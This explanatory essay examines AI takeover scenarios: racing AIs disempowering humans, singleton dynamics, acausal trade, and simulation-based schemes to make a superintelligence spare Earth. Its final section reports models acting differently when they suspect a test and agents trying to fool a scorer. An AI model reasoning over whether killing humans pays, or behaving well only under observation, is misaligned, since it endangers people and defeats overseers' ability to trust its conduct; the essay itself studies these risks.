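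Critch tells the story three times, changing who does what, but it always ends the same way. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, governments demand detailed reports from the companies, but countries with looser rules attract more business, so stricter countries have to relax their rules or fall behind. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, who will get there even if different people take the lead or someone briefly wanders off. Fixing or shutting down one company wouldn't be enough, because competition would push another into its place.

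The story needs a reason why companies that work for human owners would let those owners suffocate. A company whose AI really served its shareholders could grow as fast as its rivals and still spend some of the proceeds on keeping its shareholders alive. If oxygen became scarce, its AI would work as hard to secure oxygen as to secure electricity. So either the AIs have stopped serving their owners, or each AI wants to prevent the disaster but can't do so alone.

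The second possibility is a familiar collective action problem. Suppose 100 companies can each earn 1 by running a process that does 3 worth of damage, spread equally over all of them. A company that runs the process gains 1 and bears only 0.03 of the damage it causes, so every company runs it. Each then bears 3 in total damage and ends up with 1 − 3 = −2. Superintelligences running these companies should be better than humans at noticing this and agreeing to stop.

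But competing AIs would agree to stop causing damage only if it mattered to them. They would have good reasons to keep a shared power grid working, whereas losing oxygen might not hurt them. An agreement between AIs that no longer served their owners would therefore tend to protect what machines need. The people in Critch's story are in danger more because no one still making the decisions needs air than because the AIs can't cooperate.

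Competition could lead a board of directors to lose control of its company to an AI chief executive without ever deciding to give it up. At first the AI might consult the board about every major decision. If rivals move faster by skipping this step, the board may tell its AI to act without consulting it, even though every board would prefer that all companies kept consulting theirs. Critch recommends reducing competitive pressure to a tolerable level as well as giving individual AIs strong preferences against human extinction.

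### Being outbid

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains why economies and governments might stop serving people even if each AI did what its user asked. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the American economy, and workers have received around 60% of its income for over a century. Companies look after people partly because they need people's labour and money. If AI does the work, most people lose their wages, and companies then have less reason to make what those people want.

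States also depend on people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, where they can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by taxes on AI companies to one funded by oil. Such governments have less need to respond to their citizens. People might ask the state to share out the profits from AI, but they would then rely on it for income when it no longer needed their work or taxes.

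In the milder outcome, people stay rich while their influence shrinks. In the worse one, AIs outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Suppose a family earns $10,000 a year and spends $2,000 of it on food. AIs then buy up farmland for solar panels, and the price of food rises tenfold while the family's income only doubles. Food now costs the family $20,000 a year, its entire income. This can happen without anyone attacking or robbing the family, even if the economy is growing faster than ever.

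What people own matters a great deal. A family with its own farm could keep eating and would become richer as land prices rose, while a family with savings in cash could starve. The growth race suggests a similar policy for a country. A law that kept enough farmland and power stations permanently off the market would cost a growing AI economy a shrinking share of its output, whereas the share spent on benefits that rose with total output would not shrink. But people would need enough political power to pass and defend the law, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that power to decline along with people's economic importance.

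*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes this kind of loss of control as unintentional and spread across many agents, with no single defining event. It therefore suggests that testing individual AIs wouldn't be enough, and that much of prevention would involve managing how AI enters society and making sure people's needs are met.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions the assumption in such scenarios, including Kulveit and colleagues', that AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose power. This is a real gap, because if millions of people lost their incomes while humans still ran the power stations, strikes and unrest could halt the process long before it became irreversible. But people might not protest early enough. In Kulveit and colleagues' simplified model, wages grow at first and then collapse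 before full automation, so workers would have little reason to strike in the early period, when their labour was most needed.

### Must there be one winner?

The writer A. Nobody claims that a conflict between AIs can have only one winner. Even if 99% of AIs want to cooperate, one that is determined to destroy the others makes cooperation unsafe, so all of them must strike first. If so, rivalry is only a short stage on the way to a singleton.

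But if the AIs are fairly evenly matched, a dangerous one also gives the others a reason to join forces against it. An AI that attacked a peaceful rival as a precaution would lose a possible ally and show the others that it was dangerous.

The essay compares the situation to the spread of nuclear weapons, which countries built because they couldn't be sure others wouldn't. But that comparison counts against the essay's conclusion, because nine countries have nuclear weapons today and none has eliminated the others.

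A first strike also has to destroy every copy of the target. Suppose an AI has 20 hidden backups, and its attacker has a 95% chance of finding each one independently. The chance of finding them all is 0.95^20, or 36%. With 100 backups it is 0.6%. A single flaw in how the AI hides its backups might expose all of them at once, so the real chance could be much higher. The writer A. Nobody accepts that some copies might survive, and suggests that an attacker would wait until it was sure of destroying them all. If it never became sure, the two AIs might coexist for a very long time.

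Peace between AIs could still fail. If AIs occasionally destroyed or absorbed one another and no new ones appeared, eventually only one would be left. But new ones probably would appear, because AIs can build successors with different goals and the goals of copies can diverge. A single winner is most likely if one AI gets far ahead before the others can hide backups or form alliances, which is also how a fast takeoff produces a singleton.

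### Rivals or a single AI

An AI without rivals has no other AI to restrain it, so people have to rely on its goals or on whatever ability they have to fight back. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi points out that insurgents often inflict heavy losses on much stronger enemies. Filan adds that the more valuable things AIs own, the easier it is to destroy something valuable, although the AIs might also have much better security. If people could destroy resources worth 2 while losing a war, an attack that gained the AI only 1 would leave it worse off. Such losses would be even more dangerous for an AI with rivals, because the rivals could take advantage of them.

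AIs can also agree to limit a race. If both AIs in the growth example always left 5% to humans, neither would fall behind, and each would still double about every 32 days. But an AI that secretly stopped contributing would be 52% larger than the other after a year. If they inspected each other every month, a cheater could get only about 3.5% ahead before the other noticed and stopped contributing too. So such an agreement depends on frequent inspections, and the AIs would need some reason to include humans in it.

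A single AI wouldn't need such an agreement. It could give people 5% of everything forever without falling behind a rival, and people couldn't be caught in a war between AIs. If it cared about humans even slightly, they might be better off than under several competing AIs that cared just as much.

Suppose each AI has a 30% chance of caring enough to let humans live, independently of the others. With one AI, people survive with a probability of 30%. With three, the answer depends on what the caring ones can do. If one protector is enough to hold off the rest, people survive with a probability of

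1 − 0.7^3

or about 66%. If one hostile AI is enough to kill everyone, all three have to care, and the probability is 0.3^3, or less than 3%. Rivals therefore help humans if defending them is easier than attacking them, and make things worse if a single AI could kill everyone with something like an engineered disease.

The figures also hold only if the AIs' goals are independent. If developers trained the AIs so similarly that either all of them cared or none did, the chance would be 30% however many there were.

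## Could a superintelligence be restrained by stronger observers it cannot see?

An AI more powerful than all its rivals would have nobody on Earth to fear. It could still wonder whether something stronger existed elsewhere and would one day respond to how it had treated humans.

Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, argues that there is probably a "cosmic host", the being or beings whose preferences and agreements prevail at the largest scale. The host could consist of civilisations that span galaxies, the operators of a simulation we live in, other superintelligences or a god. He gives several separate reasons. If advanced civilisations run many simulations of histories like ours, we may well be in one. If the universe is infinite, it contains infinitely many advanced civilisations, even if none is close enough for us to see. Humans may also build a superintelligence that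 joins the host.

To restrain an AI, an observer has to exist, find out how the AI treated humans, and do something about it. The chance of punishment is again a product:

p = chance that it exists × chance that it finds out × chance that it responds

Simulators could watch everything the AI does. Aliens might not find out what it did until millions of years later, and a superintelligence in a distant galaxy might have to infer what it did without ever seeing Earth.

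### Simulators

An AI that has just taken over the world might be unsure whether the world is real. People have hoped to exploit this doubt since at least 2007, when Rolf Nelson suggested doing so on an online message board. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* briefly mentions the idea under the name "anthropic capture". *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) develops it into a detailed proposal.

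He assumes that some civilisations like ours build a superintelligence that shares their goals, and then settle a large part of the universe. They could spend a tiny fraction of their resources on simulating societies that are about to build AI. Whenever an AI takes over one of these simulated worlds, the simulation's operators watch what it does next. It passes if it stops other dangerous AIs from appearing, leaves people free on Earth, and rewrites its code so that it will never harm them. The operators then reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. If it harms people, or tries to find out whether it is in a simulation before it has rewritten its code, it gets at most a computer to run on.

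An AI that took over our world would not know whether it was in one of these simulations. Let s be the chance that it is, and suppose it wants as many paperclips as possible. Sparing Earth would gain it ten planets in a simulation and cost it one planet in reality, so it should spare Earth if

10s > 1 − s

which means s has to be above 1/11, or about 9%.

Suppose 100 civilisations like ours build a superintelligence and only five keep control of it. If each of the five runs two simulations, there are 10 simulated takeovers and 95 real ones. Each AI that takes over then has a 9.5% chance of being in a simulation, which is enough for all of them to spare their Earths. The five civilisations have given away 100 planets to save 95. If they ran only one simulation each, the chance would be 5%, too low to save anybody. So the lucky civilisations that keep control have to give away more planets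 than they save for the unlucky ones. Matolcsi says that his proposal involves no trick, despite its title.

They could also run one simulation each and give the AI 20 planets, since an AI that counts paperclips cares only about the total it receives. Matolcsi prefers many small rewards because a less calculating AI might consider only whether it was probably in a simulation.

Matolcsi was partly answering Nate Soares, who had argued in 2022 that clever reasoning about simulations would not save people from an AI they had failed to control. Such people have nothing to offer that the AI can't take, and they can't pay it out of whatever it leaves them. Matolcsi's payments avoid this problem because they come from worlds where humans stayed in control. But Soares thought there might be too few of these worlds. On one interpretation of quantum physics, every chance event splits the world into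 branches in which different things happen. If staying in control depended on winning 75 coin tosses, humans would succeed in only about one in 40 billion trillion branches. Even if the people in those branches gave up everything they had, they could hardly buy a single star for the people in the rest.

Matolcsi replies that the people making the offer don't need to come from branches that split off recently. A civilisation whose history diverged from ours 200 years ago might be much more competent but still similar enough that the AI would expect its people to make the same offer.

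Whether they would keep such a promise is less certain. In a comment on Matolcsi's post, Wei Dai compares him to a child who vows to spend all his money on comic books when he grows up. Matolcsi answers that an adult probably would honour a promise to spend one part in a hundred million. But an adult would hardly miss so small a sum, whereas Dai thinks a future civilisation might value every extra planet as much as the first. This is a commitment problem, because the AI has to rely on a promise from people who will already be safe when they have to keep it.

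In *Message to Any Future AI*, Turchin (2021) addresses his reasons for sparing humanity to the AI itself. Matolcsi also hopes that a future AI will read his post and take it as evidence that somebody would reward an AI for sparing humanity.

An AI that had conquered its universe could run simulations too. In the example, AIs control 95 of the 100 worlds, so they could run 19 times as many simulations as humans could. One commenter suggests they would use them to convince their younger selves that they were free to do as they liked. But these simulations wouldn't affect the choice of an AI trying to gain planets if it could neither gain nor lose any in them. The victorious AIs would have to reward younger ones for harming humans, and offer more than humans offer for sparing them. This would be easier with an AI that cared only about its own survival, because keeping it running would take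 very few resources. Matolcsi admits he doesn't know how such an AI would choose.

### Alien civilisations

Aliens could find out about humans by meeting the AI or studying what it had left behind, but probably not soon. Matolcsi argues that the nearest expanding civilisation is probably at least 100 million light years away, because otherwise it would already have taken Earth. Even if it were that close, and it and the AI expanded towards each other at nearly the speed of light, they would not meet for about 50 million years, which would give the AI plenty of time to prepare its account of what happened.

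Astronomers elsewhere might notice a superintelligence earlier if it built on a huge scale, since any computer gives off waste heat. But they couldn't tell from the heat what had happened to the people. *What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026), a critique of Bostrom's argument, points out that even neighbouring civilisations might be able to verify only what happens near their shared border.

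A cautious AI could preserve some evidence of good behaviour. Eight billion healthy humans would be very convincing, but a small colony or detailed scans of people's brains might be enough. Fear of aliens could therefore save only a few people.

Aliens would also need a reason to care how a superintelligence behaves. Bostrom suggests they might be benevolent, or might want one agent to behave well because that would influence a third agent. The host might also have shared norms, as countries have the Geneva Conventions. Bostrom therefore recommends building superintelligences that are modest and cooperative towards the host.

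But the host might not take the humans' side. Bostrom considers the possibility that nearly all AIs that escape their makers' control end up with the same goal. If the host consisted mostly of such AIs, it might prefer that humans lose control of their AI too, because that would produce another AI with the same goal. He also lists several ways the host might divide influence over its norms. One gives more votes to more powerful civilisations, which would leave humans with very little influence.

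Other aliens might not get involved. The critique describes civilisations that stay out of others' affairs on principle, and some that hide for fear of being attacked, like the ones in Liu Cixin's novels. Another kind values variety so much that it never sends messages, since recipients might start to resemble the sender.

In 2018 Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković proposed that advanced civilisations might shut down most of their computers for billions of years, until the universe is colder and computing is more efficient. Dormant civilisations would mainly want to stop others from using up the resources they were saving. They would have a reason to punish an AI for expanding, but not for killing the people who built it. An AI that feared them might confine itself to one planet, which could be bad for the humans there, because it would have more use for that planet.

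### Superintelligences in other galaxies

Scott Alexander's short story *The Demiurge's Older Brother* (Slate Star Codex, 2017) is about an AI that negotiates with a superintelligence it has never met. Soon after it wakes up, the AI concludes that an older one almost certainly exists and will destroy it. It can't contact this older AI, so it builds a model of it and bargains with the model.

According to the model, the older AI was in the same position when it first became active, because it couldn't know that it was the first. Both AIs do better if they follow a rule that the stronger one spares the weaker and leaves it some room to pursue its goals. Each is then almost certain to keep something, whereas without the rule each might have a 50% chance of losing everything.

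This is called acausal trade because neither side's action causes the other's. In his AXRP interview with Assadi, Filan describes two agents in different galaxies who can't talk to each other, but each could do something the other would value.

To see how this might protect humans, suppose an AI on Earth wants paperclips and an AI in another galaxy wants living creatures to be safe. Each can work out that minds like the other probably exist, and that it could help them while giving up little of what it wants. The AI on Earth could spare humans, and the distant AI could make some paperclips.

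The distant AI then decides to make paperclips only if it predicts that the AI on Earth will spare humans, which it does by working out how an AI in that position would reason. If its predictions are good, the extra paperclips will be made only if the AI on Earth does spare humans. That AI gives up one planet by sparing Earth, so it comes out ahead if it expects the distant AI to fill two planets with paperclips in return.

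The AI gains nothing by hiding what it did to humans, because the distant AI never looks at Earth and, if its model is accurate, has already predicted any attempt to hide the killing. This distinguishes acausal trade from reputation among AIs that meet.

In 2017 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a simpler form of cooperation that requires no bargaining. It relies on the fact that agents who reason alike will tend to make the same choice. Take the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with its payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and let a be the chance that a distant agent makes the same choice as you. Cooperating is worth 3a on average. Defecting is worth

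1 × a + 5 × (1 − a) = 5 − 4a

so cooperating is better if a is above 5/7, or about 71%. A copy of you would easily meet this condition. A stranger who is only 60% likely to choose as you do would not.

Many people reject this reasoning because your choice has no effect on the distant agent, and you get more by defecting whatever that agent does. An AI that counts only the effects it causes would therefore defect and ignore partners it can never reach.

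Even if an AI accepts the argument for cooperating with distant agents, that argument weakens the less those agents resemble it. *What can we say about the cosmic host* makes this point and adds that alien minds may not reason in any way we would recognise. An AI on Earth would probably resemble other AIs much more than it resembled humans. It might therefore help distant AIs achieve their goals while doing nothing for people on Earth, unless some of those AIs wanted it to spare humans.

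The older AI in Alexander's story does make such a demand. A biological civilisation created it, and it would never have existed if another AI had destroyed that civilisation first. It therefore threatens to destroy any AI that has not committed to sparing civilisations that might build a superintelligence.

The younger AI objects that the older one has no reason to carry out this threat, because once it exists, its existence no longer depends on its creators' survival. The older AI responds with Parfit's hitchhiker, a thought experiment in which a driver finds a man stranded in the desert and will rescue him only if he will pay when they reach town. Once he is safe, the man gains nothing by paying. But the driver is a good judge of character, so only people who really would pay get rescued. Similarly, an AI that would carry out its threat might exist only because others predicted that it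 would and spared its creators.

A reader of Slate Star Codex objected that an AI considering this argument already exists, and nothing it does can change that. It might do better to make peace with the other AIs and conquer any civilisation that hasn't built one yet. The reader added that punishing an AI that had already done this could take a lot of resources, because its conquests would have made it stronger.

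The bargain might also fail to protect humans from an AI they built themselves. It covers civilisations that might build a superintelligence in the future, so it would protect us from alien AIs until we built one of our own. Our AI could then argue that we no longer qualified because we had already built it. The story ends with humans living happily under an AI, but nothing in the bargain requires that AI to be kind to them.

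### What it costs to spare Earth

Earth blocks sunlight over a disc with an area of πr², where r is its radius. By the time the light reaches Earth's distance d from the sun, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4πd². Earth's share is therefore

r² / 4d² = 6,371² / (4 × 149,600,000²)

or about 4.5 parts in ten billion.

An AI that stayed in the solar system might lose only the sunlight that reaches Earth by sparing the planet. If it would lose everything when punished, it should spare Earth whenever the chance of punishment was above one in 2.2 billion.

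Ordinary scepticism won't push the chance that low. The critique of Bostrom finds five assumptions in his argument: advanced minds are broadly rational, they can coordinate, they have stable preferences about the wider universe, those preferences give others a reason to comply, and a superintelligence can discover what they are. If each had a 50% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would still be about 3%, roughly 70 million times the threshold.

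An AI that spared Earth would give up matter as well as sunlight. Earth contains about half of the matter in the four inner planets. The AI could get rock and metal from Mercury or the asteroids, but Earth is the largest supply close to the sun.

For an AI that wanted to spread through the universe, delay could be a much bigger loss. Matolcsi thinks the fastest way to launch probes might be to turn the whole Earth into a factory, which would make it uninhabitable. He cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts about three more galaxies permanently out of reach, because the universe is expanding. If each has 100 billion stars, the AI would lose almost 10,000 stars every second it waited, far more than it would lose by giving up Earth's sunlight forever.

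The universe is so large that a year's delay would lose the AI only a tiny fraction of what it could reach, one part in five billion by Ord's figure. If alien civilisations are also expanding towards us, Matolcsi puts the loss at no more than one part in 100 million.

| What the AI gives up | Share of what it could have | Chance of losing everything that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Earth's sunlight, if it stays in the solar system | 4.5 parts in ten billion | 1 in 2.2 billion |
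| One year, with no aliens nearby | 2 parts in ten billion | 1 in 5 billion |
| One year, with aliens expanding towards it | Up to 1 part in 100 million | 1 in 100 million |
| Ten years, with aliens expanding towards it | Up to 1 part in ten million | 1 in ten million |

Sparing Earth might not delay the AI. It could build its factories on Mars, and it would probably want to think for a while before sending out probes that it might not be able to control. But if it did lose a year, ten planets would be far too few to make up for it. Matolcsi would offer more, and he thinks enough people care about their families and friends to give up one part in ten million of humanity's future resources.

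No reward on this scale would protect people during the takeover. If two AIs were racing for control of the universe, even a slightly better chance of winning would be worth more than any number of planets. Matolcsi expects that such an AI would have no reason to bomb Papua New Guinea but might well bomb the United States.

### Which way would the observer lean?

An argument about invisible beings who reward good behaviour sounds like theology. Slate Star Codex's *The Hour I First Believed* (2018) uses acausal trade and simulations to speculate about God. Alexander published it on 1 April so that he could always claim to be joking.

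In the 17th century, Blaise Pascal argued that people should live as believers, because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite sacrifice. One standard objection is that many gods are possible. Another god might reward unbelievers or punish anyone who worshipped the wrong god, and Pascal's reasoning would apply equally to that one.

An AI could raise the same objection. Some observers might punish it for sparing humans. A simulator might be testing whether it expands as fast as possible, or an older AI might want all biological life gone before it can build competitors. If p₁ is the chance of losing L for harming humans and p₂ is the chance of losing L for sparing them, the AI should spare them only if

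(p₁ − p₂) × L > g

where g is what it would gain by harming them. If both chances are one in a million, they cancel out, and the AI takes Earth for its sunlight.

The two chances don't need to differ by much. If p₁ were a tenth of a percent higher than p₂, the difference would be one in a billion, about twice what is needed to justify giving up the sunlight. But if p₂ were higher by the same amount, the AI would have an extra reason to kill everyone. People who rely on unseen observers therefore need to show that p₁ is larger, not just that observers might exist.

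On AXRP, Assadi and Filan disagreed about whether anyone can show this. Assadi accepts that he could trade with a distant person he knew well enough to simulate. But he thinks it makes no sense to trade with beings he knows nothing about, because he could invent one with any preferences and would then have to satisfy it. He cites Roko's basilisk, an imaginary future AI that tortures people who didn't help create it, as an example of where such trading leads.

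Filan answered that we do know something about distant beings. He drew on Oesterheld's argument that at least 1% or so of them probably arose through something like biological evolution, which makes it easier to guess what they are like. Some will want to cooperate, and Filan thinks evolution is less likely to produce beings that want to sabotage cooperation, because they would gain little by it. Assadi replied that beings with no objection to cooperation itself might still punish us for helping our partners, because they want the opposite of what our partners want. He considers evolution a very weak constraint on what a being might value.

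Filan is right that not all imaginable beings are equally likely, but we can't infer from this which of them would want humans to survive. Human simulators come much closer to meeting Assadi's condition, because an AI trained on human writing would know a lot about what people want. Matolcsi also argues that human descendants have at least as much reason to simulate Earth as anyone else, and probably more. So the case for sparing humans is considerably stronger with human simulators than with aliens or distant AIs, provided that some humans somewhere succeed and still want to reward an AI for sparing humans.

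A threat may also fail because the AI refuses on principle to give in, just as an AI that cared about humans might refuse to be blackmailed by a rival. The older AI in Alexander's story relies on a threat, while Matolcsi tries to make an offer. He would let even an AI that failed the test keep running, partly for moral reasons and partly so that an AI that ignores threats could still accept the offer.

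An AI might also dismiss this argument and take over the world anyway. Matolcsi observes that some people are very shrewd in politics but would never give up something real for hypothetical simulators, and an AI could have the same attitude.

### Would the doubt last?

As time passed, an AI would learn more about whether anyone was watching. Suppose it initially thinks there is a 50% chance that it is in one of Matolcsi's simulations. If so, there is a 90% chance that the operators will reveal themselves within ten years. When ten years have gone by and nothing has happened, the chance that it is in a simulation has fallen to

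(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) = 1/11

which is exactly the point at which the offer of ten planets stops being worth one Earth. After another quiet decade the chance is about 1%, and the AI would do better to take Earth. Even if it stood to lose everything, the same rate of decline would bring the chance below one in 2.2 billion within a century.

The AI would also be spreading into space, so the operators would have to simulate more and more of the universe to keep deceiving it. Matolcsi expects the AI to become increasingly confident that the universe is real. Bostrom similarly argues that some of the practical reasons to respect the cosmic host's norms depend on not knowing one's own situation, so a better-informed civilisation might no longer have them.

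This is why Matolcsi's operators reward the AI only if it rewrites its code early, while it is still unsure. It would then go on sparing humans after it had stopped believing in the simulation. But to make the change permanent, the AI would have to guarantee that neither it nor any of its successors would ever drop the rule. Its human makers had just failed to solve a similar problem. Matolcsi thinks the AI would want to solve it anyway before building anything smarter than itself, since otherwise it might lose control of its successors.

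Distant superintelligences wouldn't necessarily lose their influence in this way, because the AI never expected to see them. Their influence depends on arguments about what kinds of minds exist and how they reason, so it would last if better reasoning supported those arguments and disappear if the AI found a mistake in them.

### Models that suspect a test

Current AI models sometimes behave better when they think somebody is testing them. Apollo Research, which tests AIs for deception, investigated this with OpenAI in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). They trained models to reason about rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking instructions or hiding relevant information. The rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4% across their tests.

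However, the models' written reasoning often included remarks that they might be in a test. The researchers found evidence that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. So some of the improvement may have come from the awareness, and might not carry over to situations that don't look like tests.

AIs don't always behave well when they know they are being tested. The agents in the Hugging Face incident knew that a scorer would judge their work, and they tried to fool it. A superintelligence that suspected it was in a simulation might likewise try to work out what the simulators could see. Matolcsi's rules forbid this but can't prevent it in the real world.

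Current models also don't seem very inclined to defer to a cosmic host. *What can we say about the cosmic host* reports early results from a test of how far different written principles changed several language models' attitudes to the questions Bostrom raises. Models from the same family tended to share a position, and they kept returning to a human-centred view even when the principles pointed elsewhere. This is mildly encouraging, but if these models spared humans, it would probably be because of their training, not because they feared a stronger being.

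A model in a safety test usually has good clues that it is being tested, and it knows roughly what the testers want because the same kind of people trained it. An AI guessing about aliens or simulators would have neither advantage. The experiments show that a fairly strong suspicion of being tested can change how a model behaves for the length of a task. They don't test whether a one-in-a-billion chance of being watched would have any effect, or whether a model would commit to behaving well even after it became sure that nobody was watching.
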